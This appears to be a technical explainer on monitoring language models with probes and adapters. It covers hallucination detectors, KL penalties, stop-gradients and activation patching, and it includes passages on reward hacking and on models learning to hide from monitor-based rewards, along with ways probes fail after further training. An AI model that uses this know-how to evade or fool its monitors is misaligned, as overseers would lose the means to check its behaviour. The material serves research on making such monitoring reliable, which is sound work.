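With both the introspection adapter and the task-specific one, reports also tend to include a made-up trigger even when they describe the behaviour correctly. One report was right about the switch to French but gave the trigger as a greeting in Spanish from the user. An auditor who tested only that trigger would wrongly conclude that the whole report was false.

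These controls all test what *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls grounding: whether changing the internal property would change the report. A report can be accurate without being grounded. For example, if most models in a collection flatter their users, an adapter that always reports flattery will usually be right. An auditor can check for this by applying the same adapter to the original model and to other models fine-tuned from it, and discounting any report that appears equally often in all of them.

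*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a control that doesn't require the auditor to know whether the report is true. It uses pairs of adapters that make the same decisions equally well, but only one of them faithfully reports its reasons. The method estimates how much each component of an adapter contributes to the decisions and to the reports, then measures how similar the two sets of estimates are. If the same components produce both, the report is more likely to be grounded in the decision. The paper confirms the estimates by patching activations from one task into the other.

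## Adapters that run while the model is answering

A developer can avoid the extra computation of a second pass by leaving the adapter on while the model writes its answer. The detector then adds little computation to what the model already does. It scores each token as it appears, so the system can flag an invented citation before the model finishes the sentence. However, the developer gives up the read-only guarantee.

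Obeso and colleagues trained hallucination detectors with and without adapters and measured how much each one changed the model's answers. This comparison is a good test of whether adapters are worth running while the model is answering.

### Training the detector

Obeso and colleagues started from long answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for the entities in each answer (names, dates, quantities and citations) and marked each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Entities in the last two categories count as invented. Each token takes its entity's label, and tokens outside any entity count as genuine.

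These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. When the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as invented. So some of a detector's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

The detector scores each token with a linear probe that reads the activation at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The LoRA version uses the same kind of probe but adds adapters to all the layers before the probe, and training adjusts the adapters together with the probe's weights w and constant b.

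An invented entity can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong. The training loss therefore has one part for tokens and another for whole entities. Suppose the three tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token part gives losses of 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, while the entity part uses only the highest score and gives 0.11. If the date were genuine, the entity part would be −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, so a single high score would cause a large loss. Training begins with the token part alone and gradually shifts to the entity part.

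This loss does nothing to preserve the model's answers. The training texts are fixed, so an adapter that made the model write gibberish could still detect invented entities in them. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

L = (1 − λ)L_probe + λL_KL.

L_probe is the detection loss, and L_KL is a penalty equal to the average KL divergence between the adapted model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, and as λ approaches 1 the detection loss has almost no weight. They also tried a language-modelling penalty, which replaces L_KL with the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the training text.

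### The cost of better detection

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original model's on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests, so 50% means no difference.

| Detector | KL divergence per token | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
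| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

Without a penalty, the adapter makes the model lose nearly two comparisons in three and 7.5 points on MMLU. The KL penalty at λ = 0.5 removes about 96% of the divergence and keeps about 90% of the gain in AUC (0.0363 of 0.0403). Obeso and colleagues recommend this kind of penalty for practical use.

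However, their main detection results come from a different version. The detector that caught 68% of invented entities in the earlier comparison used the language-modelling penalty at λ = 0.01 and had a win rate of 34.4%. That detection rate and the divergence of 0.0046 therefore belong to two different detectors.

The win rate of 52.8% is weak evidence that the adapter improves the answers. At λ = 0.9999, where the penalty should leave the model almost unchanged, the win rate was 46.3%, with a 90% interval from 44.3% to 48.8%. Win rates evidently vary by several points for reasons these intervals do not capture.

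A model can also score well on benchmarks when its probabilities have changed a lot. With the language-modelling penalty at λ = 0.5, the model had the highest MMLU score in the table and a win rate not far below 50%, but its divergence was 13 times that of the version with a KL penalty of the same weight. The language-modelling penalty pulls the model towards the training text, which doesn't necessarily keep it close to the original model.

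The adapter improved detection fairly consistently across tasks, but not in every case. On medical questions, which were absent from training, it raised the AUC from 0.856 to 0.896. On maths problems with Llama-3.3-70B, it raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.875, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% it caught 65% of wrong solutions, compared with 69% for the linear probe.

### Detection without a live adapter

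Obeso and colleagues measured these AUCs on answers that the original model had written. The adapted model only processed the text, as it would in a second pass. A developer who has the compute to run a second copy of the model could therefore put the adapter on that copy and send it each token as the original model produces it. Detection should be as good as in the table, the user's answer would stay the same, and the adapter would need no KL penalty. The detector also doesn't have to share its weights with the model that wrote the text. Detectors built on one model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC on answers from another.

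The main advantage of a live adapter is therefore its lower cost, since running a second copy roughly doubles the computation. That is a serious expense for a chatbot with millions of users, though a developer could reserve the second copy for medical or legal questions.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, also tried to get more out of the unaltered activations. They left Qwen2.5-7B frozen and replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. On long answers with labels from Obeso and colleagues' dataset, they report an AUC of 0.953, versus 0.902 for a linear probe. But their AUC and accuracy figures for these probes are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%, which suggests a much smaller improvement.

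*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found almost no benefit from larger probes. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUCs of linear and nonlinear probes differed by at most 0.01. But on one dataset, probes reached at least 0.997 on every model, so larger probes had almost no room to improve. Neither study shows that a larger probe can match an adapter on long answers. A side network, which does its extra computation on copied activations, may have a better chance, but nobody seems to have compared one with Obeso and colleagues' adapters on the same text.

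Obeso and colleagues used an adapted model live in one experiment, with a system that abstains when a token's score is too high. They tested it on short factual questions with the KL penalty at λ = 0.5. Without the threshold, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell by more than half, from about 212 to 96. The detector clearly works to some extent on the adapted model's own text, but Obeso and colleagues consider the system impractical for real use.

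### What a divergence of 0.0046 allows

KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. For a text x, it is

D = Σ p_M(y | x) log [p_M(y | x)/p(y | x)],

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, p is the original model's probability and p_M is the probability with the monitor attached. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the two-token example, the write that lowered "approve" from 55% to 52.5% has a divergence of 0.0012, and the write that swapped the two probabilities has a divergence of 0.020.

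Pinsker's inequality limits how far probabilities can move for a given divergence. If the divergence is D, the total probability of any set of tokens, including a single token, can differ between the models by at most √(D/2). Because the square root is concave, the same limit holds for averages, so an average divergence of 0.0046 allows an average shift of at most √0.0023, or about 4.8 percentage points, per token.

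The actual shift can come very close to this limit. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.0046 would lower the probability of "approve" from 55.0% to 50.2%, almost enough to change the predicted token. A shift of this size can change which token the user gets when two are about equally likely, but it rarely matters when the model gives one token a probability of 99%.

The divergences of an answer's tokens add up. At 0.0046 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is 2.3 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in probabilities to √1.15, or 1.07, which is uninformative because probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The limit stops being useful at about 435 tokens, a fairly ordinary length for a chatbot's answer. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter for large divergences, gives a limit of √(1 − e^(−2.3)), or 0.95, which is hardly better.

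A divergence of 2.3 nats means that an answer written by the adapted model is typically about ten times as likely under that model as under the original, since e^2.3 is about 10. The answer isn't necessarily worse or even noticeably different in content. A good answer can be worded in many ways, and the benchmark results suggest that quality hardly changed. But a per-token divergence that looks negligible doesn't show that users will get nearly the same answers as before.

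The total of 2.3 nats also assumes that the average would be the same over text the adapted model wrote, which is the text needed to measure the divergence between whole answers. Obeso and colleagues instead took the average over the original model's answers to 750 prompts, giving both models the same preceding text at every position and comparing their next predictions. If the adapted model chooses a different word at token 20 of a real answer, its remaining 480 predictions follow text that the measurement didn't cover, where the divergence could be larger or smaller.

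Measuring the divergence on text from both models would help. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this after training Gemma-3-12B to invent fewer facts. On both kinds of text, the average divergence from the original model was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, although it varied a lot between training runs. They wanted to change the model's behaviour on unsupported claims, so this difference was welcome. For a monitor, the same result would mean that the answers had changed most where the monitor was supposed to be observing them.

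An average doesn't limit the worst case, whether for single prompts, as in the earlier example of a thousand prompts, or for single tokens. Suppose the original model gives a word a probability of 99.9% and its opposite 0.1%, and the adapter reverses the two. The divergence at that token is 6.9. If this happened once in 1,500 tokens and nothing else changed, the average would still be 0.0046. If each answer is 500 tokens long, one in three could then have "safe" where the original model would have written "unsafe". There is no sign that the adapters do anything like this, but the average alone can't rule it out. A developer should at least examine the largest divergences too, though these cover only the prompts in the sample.

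### Models that hedge

An observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by inspection. Obeso and colleagues noticed one in some of their adapted models, which became more cautious about facts. Asked about a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name. The adapted model also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. Given the anagram "O UGLY NINE", the original model answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which doesn't match the letters, while the adapted model said it couldn't solve it. On a question about treating mania after childbirth, the adapted model was less specific about doses and more careful about the risks of lithium during breastfeeding.

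The evidence is a handful of anecdotal examples, all from adapters with a weak language-modelling penalty (λ = 0.01). The researchers saw the effect only when they attached the probe at the last layer, just before the model converts the activation into logits. Their main detectors attach it slightly earlier. So these examples don't show that an adapter with the recommended penalty would make a model hedge.

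The position of the probe suggests an untested explanation. For a token with label y and score p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation h is (p − y)w, so training pushes h along (y − p)w. In the two-token example, h = (2.0, 1.8), w = (−1, 1) and p = 0.45. If the label is 1, training pushes h along 0.55 × (−1, 1). Once the adapter has moved h to (1.8, 2.0), the detector's score is higher, but the model's answer has also changed from "approve" to "reject". This can happen because the probe and the logits depend on the same vector at the last layer. If the direction for "invented" overlaps with the direction for words such as "cannot confirm", an adapter that makes invented facts easier to detect will also make those words more likely.

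Most users would probably welcome a model that admits uncertainty, but the developer can no longer use the detector to measure how the model behaves without it. Suppose the developer runs the detector for a week to find out how often the model invents facts, then removes it. If the adapter made the model more cautious, the true rate without the detector is higher than the measured one.

Hedging can also upset the detector's calibration. A detector is calibrated if, among the entities it scores at 0.7, about 70% really are invented. Calibration depends on how common invented entities are. For example, a detector might catch 68% of invented entities and falsely flag 10% of genuine ones. If a quarter of all entities are invented, 69% of its alarms are correct. If the adapted model becomes more cautious and only a tenth are invented, 43% are correct, even though the detector's AUC and error rates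 haven't changed. A developer who set the threshold on the original model's text would then get three times as many false alarms per correct one as expected.

A probe's scores can also shift enough to make its threshold useless, even while it still ranks cases well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to give positive scores to problems whose answers could be derived, then kept the probe fixed while reinforcement learning changed the model. In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, the average score for problems whose answers could not be derived was between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff. Derivable problems still scored higher, averaging +22 to +27. In six other collapsed runs, on harder problems, the fixed probe kept an AUC of 0.895 to 0.953.

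That experiment involved much heavier training than a small adapter, so an adapter may not cause a shift of the same size. The risk is still real, and it applies to every other probe on the same model. If a developer has a read-only probe for cyberattacks and then adds a live adapter to detect invented citations, the cyberattack probe receives activations it was not trained on. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a test of this problem in which a safety probe stays fixed while LoRA updates of 25, 100 and 400 training steps change the model. The test tracks the false-alarm rate separately from the AUC, which can miss this kind of failure. After adding an adapter, a developer should have the adapted model write new answers, label them, and reset the thresholds of all the probes.

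### Writing through training

The reward-hacking experiments of Fel and colleagues showed that a monitor which only reads at run time may already have changed the model during training. This can happen unintentionally. If a developer trains the probe and the model together and adds the probe's loss to the model's own, the gradient (p − y)w passes from the probe into the model's weights at every step.

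*Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, and has an extra output for affordances, the actions that the objects in view make possible. In preliminary experiments, the model's ability to follow instructions collapsed when the loss on that output flowed back into the main network.

A change made by training with a probe is harder to undo than a live adapter. A developer can subtract BA to remove an adapter and recover the original weights. Removing a probe that took part in training leaves its effects in the model, and the developer can undo them only by going back to an earlier version and training again.

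The standard remedy is a stop-gradient. The probe receives h in the forward computation, but the software treats h as a constant when computing weight updates. Training still updates the probe's own w and b, but the gradient (p − y)w never reaches the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probes, recommended blocking the gradient this way so that the probes would not affect the model's training. The method is still in use. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model whose developers trained a small network to predict when an utterance should end, using a detached copy of the model's activations so that the network would not interfere with the speech. If nothing else in training depends on the probe, the finished model is the same as it would have been without one.

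A stop-gradient is not enough if the developer uses the probe's score as a reward. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, and it needs only the score to do this, not a gradient through the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a penalty based on such a score can teach a model to hide from the monitor, contrary to earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues.

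Developers nevertheless have a strong financial reason to train on probe scores. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same answers with web search would have cost about $344,000.

To make hiding harder, they had the model in training write an answer, ran the same text through a frozen copy of the original model, and used the probe to score the copy's activations. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the same arrangement to score reasoning steps that are only for show, and notes that the frozen copy keeps the boundary between good and bad scores fixed throughout training. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain that the model in training cannot cheat by shifting its own activations, because the score depends only on the text and on weights that never change.

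The model can still raise its score by changing the text. Wolf and colleagues trained a model to write exercises of suitable difficulty for another model, using a probe on a frozen copy to score them. The share of suitable coding exercises rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, so training on the score helped. But the exercises also began to converge on one topic that the probe happened to score highly. Using several probes and counting only the lowest score reduced this problem and kept most of the improvement.

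A frozen copy also doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on the finished model, whose activations may have moved away from the copy's. Prasad and colleagues tested this by using their reward probes to pick the best of 32 attempts at fixing an invented claim. The success rate was essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the original's. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run, and the probes had been selecting for the same quality throughout training. A developer who wants an independent check on the finished model needs a monitor whose scores were not used to train it.

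## Activation patching as a test of what the model uses

Suppose a model screens job applications, and a probe can read the applicant's gender from the model's activations. This doesn't show whether gender affects the recommendation, because a model can carry information it never uses. To find out, the developer has to change the activation and see whether the recommendation changes.

Even an exact account of what each layer contributes to a model's output doesn't show how much the output depends on that layer. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *reward-lens* on two reward models, whose score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final activation. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the score splits exactly into contributions from the attention layers and the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Nadaf computed these contributions by only reading activations,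 then swapped each component's output between a preferred answer and a rejected one and measured the change in the score. Across about 695 pairs of answers, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. The two measures can differ because a swap also changes what later components add to the score, which the component's own contribution doesn't include.

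### Patching one activation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which a model should continue with "he". Changing only "king" to "queen" gives a second prompt. The logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" shows which pronoun the model favours. Suppose this logit difference is +3 for the king prompt and −3 for the queen prompt.

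The researcher runs the model on the queen prompt and saves the activation at "queen" in layer 4. The researcher then runs the model on the king prompt, replaces the activation at "king" in layer 4 with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference is −2.4, the patch has moved it 5.4 of the 6 units from "he" to "she", or 90% of the way.

Repeating this in other places traces the route that the information takes. The numbers here are made up.

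| Activation taken from the queen prompt | Logit difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0 | 0% |
| "queen", layer 4 | −2.4 | 90% |
| "Paris", layer 4 | +2.9 | 2% |
| Last token, layer 4 | +3.0 | 0% |
| Last token, layer 10 | −2.7 | 95% |

In this example, the answer depends on the activation at the noun in layer 4, and by layer 10 attention has moved the gender information to the last token. A probe might also detect gender at "Paris", since that token attends to the noun, but the answer hardly depends on the activation there. Patching "The" would not change the answer, because "The" comes before the noun and has the same activation in both runs.

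All these runs are second passes, so patching never affects a user's answer, but every row of the table needs a new run. Testing each token and layer separately for a 2,000-token conversation in a 32-layer model would take 64,000 runs. Patching also needs a matched prompt, which is easy to write for the kings and queens example but hard for a long conversation with a real user. Patching is therefore better suited to auditing a model, or to checking what a monitor has picked up, than to routine monitoring.

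The result can also depend on which prompt receives the patch. Suppose an output Y is 1 if two components, A and B, are both on, and 0 otherwise. Both are on for the first prompt and off for the second. Switching A off in the first run lowers Y from 1 to 0, so A seems essential. Switching A on in the second run leaves Y at 0, so A seems irrelevant. If either component is enough to make Y equal 1, the results are reversed: switching A off does nothing, and switching it on raises Y to 1. The gap between the two measurements is the interaction,

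INT = Y(both on) − Y(only A on) − Y(only B on) + Y(both off),

which is 1 when Y needs both components and −1 when either is enough.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interaction is present in ordinary patching results, where everything that bypasses the patched component plays the role of B. The interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly between the two runs, and its maximum size grows with the distance between the original and patched activations. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.509 on a task with less similar prompts. On that last task,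 it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Researchers should keep the two prompts as similar as possible and patch in both directions.

### Patching a direction

Patching a whole activation brings over everything that differs between the two runs, not just the gender. Subspace patching changes the activation along chosen directions only. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h_king + (v · h_queen − v · h_king)v.

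If h_king = (2, 5), h_queen = (−2, 6) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (−2, 5), which takes its first coordinate from the queen run and its second from the king run. The write d = h′ − h_king always lies along v, as in steering, but the two runs determine its size.

In a real model, gender is unlikely to have a coordinate of its own, so the researcher first has to find v. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the model's weights frozen and trains v until patching along it makes the model give the answer that belongs to the other prompt. The general version learns an invertible matrix that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. It then swaps some of those coordinates between the runs and converts the result back. The researcher then tests the patch on new pairs of prompts. The share of pairs on which the model gives the intended answer is the interchange accuracy.

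DAS can find a signal spread over thousands of coordinates. But its training objective depends only on the model's answer, so v may not be a direction that the model uses without patching.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching is informative about the model's ordinary behaviour only if the model could have produced the patched activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this condition fails. Suppose all the activations for one class of input lie within a circle of radius r around a centre c, and two of them are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives c + (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the circle. Grant and colleagues prove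 that some pair of points will cause this problem for almost any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured shifts away from the natural activations in real models with three common methods, including DAS.

Some of these shifts are harmless, meaning that they don't affect the later computation. If the next weight matrix is W and the patch adds an unnatural vector u to the activation h, with Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh, and nothing after that matrix changes. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to the sign of a coordinate, changing that coordinate from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs in that context.

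A pernicious shift wakes a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four-dimensional activations. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is 0 for all four. Two other units respond to class A, and the network answers "A" whenever the three outputs add up to more than 0.

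To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally detect class A stay at 0, but the silent unit now gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the network outputs "A". This answer comes entirely from a unit that no natural input activates, but because it is the answer the researcher expected, they may wrongly conclude that the patch changed the feature the network uses for class A.

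A patch can also cause a change in behaviour that appears only in another context. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context input to the network. With the patch, the answer switches to C once the context value passes 0.75, whereas without it no value below 1 produces a C. A researcher who tested the patch only at lower values would think it only turned B into A.

How much a shift matters depends on the claim. The pathway is irrelevant if the claim is only that adding a certain vector makes the model say "she". But to show that the model itself uses that direction to choose pronouns, evidence that depends on a silent pathway is worthless. An auditor who wants to know why a model acted as it did needs evidence for the second kind of claim.

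Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the shifts by adding a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same features. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small synthetic network, directions trained with a version of this penalty also transferred better to new classes. They point out that a hidden pathway could still be active even when the shift is smaller.

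### The dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can create an "interpretability illusion". Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ also holds x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0.

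The inputs 5 and 1 have activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching from the first into the second along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the second, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, so v appears to be where the network stores its input, even though the patch didn't change h₃. The difference between the inputs along v comes from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and the patch changes the output through h₂, which is normally inactive. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

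Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small using unfinished sentences. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model correctly completes it with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names and patched between sentences with opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

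| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix turns 3,072 coordinates into 768, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Without the disconnected part, the patch loses most of its effect. Replacing the entire MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, so this MLP apparently doesn't pass on the order of the names. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues define the disconnected part as the part ignored by the three attention heads that copy the name. This direction keeps nearly all its effect without that part. They consider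 this direction a genuine success for DAS.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would label the correct direction an illusion too.

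This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the formula for subspace patching requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the misleading direction then also passes, because only one direction in the toy network affects its output and both remaining vectors lie along it. The test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network this small, with or without rescaling, so the dispute has to be settled on real models.

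For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues emphasise how often the answer changes. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and their own replication gave about 4% and 70%. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also criticise the measure in the table because it would count a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

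Makelov and colleagues seem to be right about this MLP. Replacing its whole activation had no useful effect, while replacing one direction did. The MLP could contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names. Wu and colleagues are right that an interchange accuracy of 4% should make a researcher suspicious from the start.

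They also have a good objection to a second experiment, on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained on one pair may do no more than produce one memorised answer, so the result is weak evidence of how DAS performs when trained on many examples and tested on others.

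### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so nobody can tell how well a method for detecting them works. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

a = relu(u · x − b),

where x is the input to an MLP at the last token and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any of their prompts, so the unit gives exactly 0 on all of them and the model behaves as before. A patch that pushes x further along u wakes the unit, which then pushes the answer one way or the other. Each experiment had 24 such units.

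Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successes were genuine. If a patch changed "he" to "she" with the pathways on but not with them off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The tasks were the he/she prompts and the choice between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural noun. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including tests on unmodified models.

In Liu and Chen's tests, measuring how unnatural the patched activation is did not reliably identify wrong-mechanism successes. They tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. On the gender task, the AUCs ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to the natural activations than the genuine ones did. The highest AUC on either task was 0.62. Liu and Chen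 suggest that a small, natural-looking shift can activate a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

A related check in Nadaf's library flags a patch as suspicious if it has a large effect and the activation is far from natural ones by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model, task and type of pathway. A researcher can't rely on such a detector without knowing in advance which case applies.

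Searches that optimise for success made the problem much worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with hidden pathways planted in the model. For the three pathway types that push neurons outside their usual range, the pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. They then barred DAS from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions in which the activations varied most. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender prompts, and at least three quarters of those successes came mainly from the pathways. On the is/are task, where the natural signal is strong, the pathways accounted for at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 when DAS was unrestricted, but for 47% to 76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

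### Checking the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector examines what happens after the patch. They record the range of each neuron in the later MLPs on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. Then they repeat the patched run with each of these neurons forced back into its range, and measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears. In Grant and colleagues' four-dimensional example, the range of the silent unit is 0. Forcing it back to 0 lowers the total from 0.5 to 0 and removes the answer "A". A harmless shift never reaches the later neurons, so it passes the test.

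For pathways that push individual neurons outside their natural range, the AUC among successful interventions was 0.82 to 1.00. This result follows partly from the design, because one type of pathway consists of new units that are always silent on natural prompts. Forcing those units to 0 is nearly the same operation as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They present these results as a sanity check.

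The harder type spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural. Similarly, a height of 195 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each within the normal range for adults, but hardly anyone has both. On these pathways, the AUC was between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity reached 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's is/are task. It scored 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on the gender task, so these cases remain unsolved.

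The measurement can also help during training. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for unnatural activity in the later layers. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, which succeeded less often and still relied mainly on out-of-range pathways in at least 92% of its successes.

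Liu and Chen also applied the detector to unmodified models, because tests on planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. They flagged a success if forcing the later neurons into range removed more than the model's typical preference for the right answer. For ordinary patching and unrestricted DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and none in Qwen. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ran a restricted search that could not use the main direction of variation or the direction DAS had already found, and still flagged none of its 2,232 successes. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than Liu and Chen excluded.

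Qwen was the exception. On the is/are task, Liu and Chen flagged 49 of 154 successes with the top direction of variation excluded and 47 of 155 with the top four excluded, about 30% each time. All of these came from patches at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, there is no known right answer to compare them with.

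These results are reassuring about ordinary patches, but 0.8% is a good estimate only for pathways the detector can find. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, and at most 2.6% when it didn't. The low rates don't contradict Makelov and colleagues, who found their illusion inside an MLP, because these tests patched the residual stream.

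### Self-repair

The errors so far make an unused direction look important, but the opposite error is also common. A researcher can test a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated prompt. The answer may hardly change even when the component is important, because later components can make up for the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer that supported the right answer, a later attention layer often supported it more than before, and some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts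 of a network during training and that some researchers had suggested as the cause of such backups.

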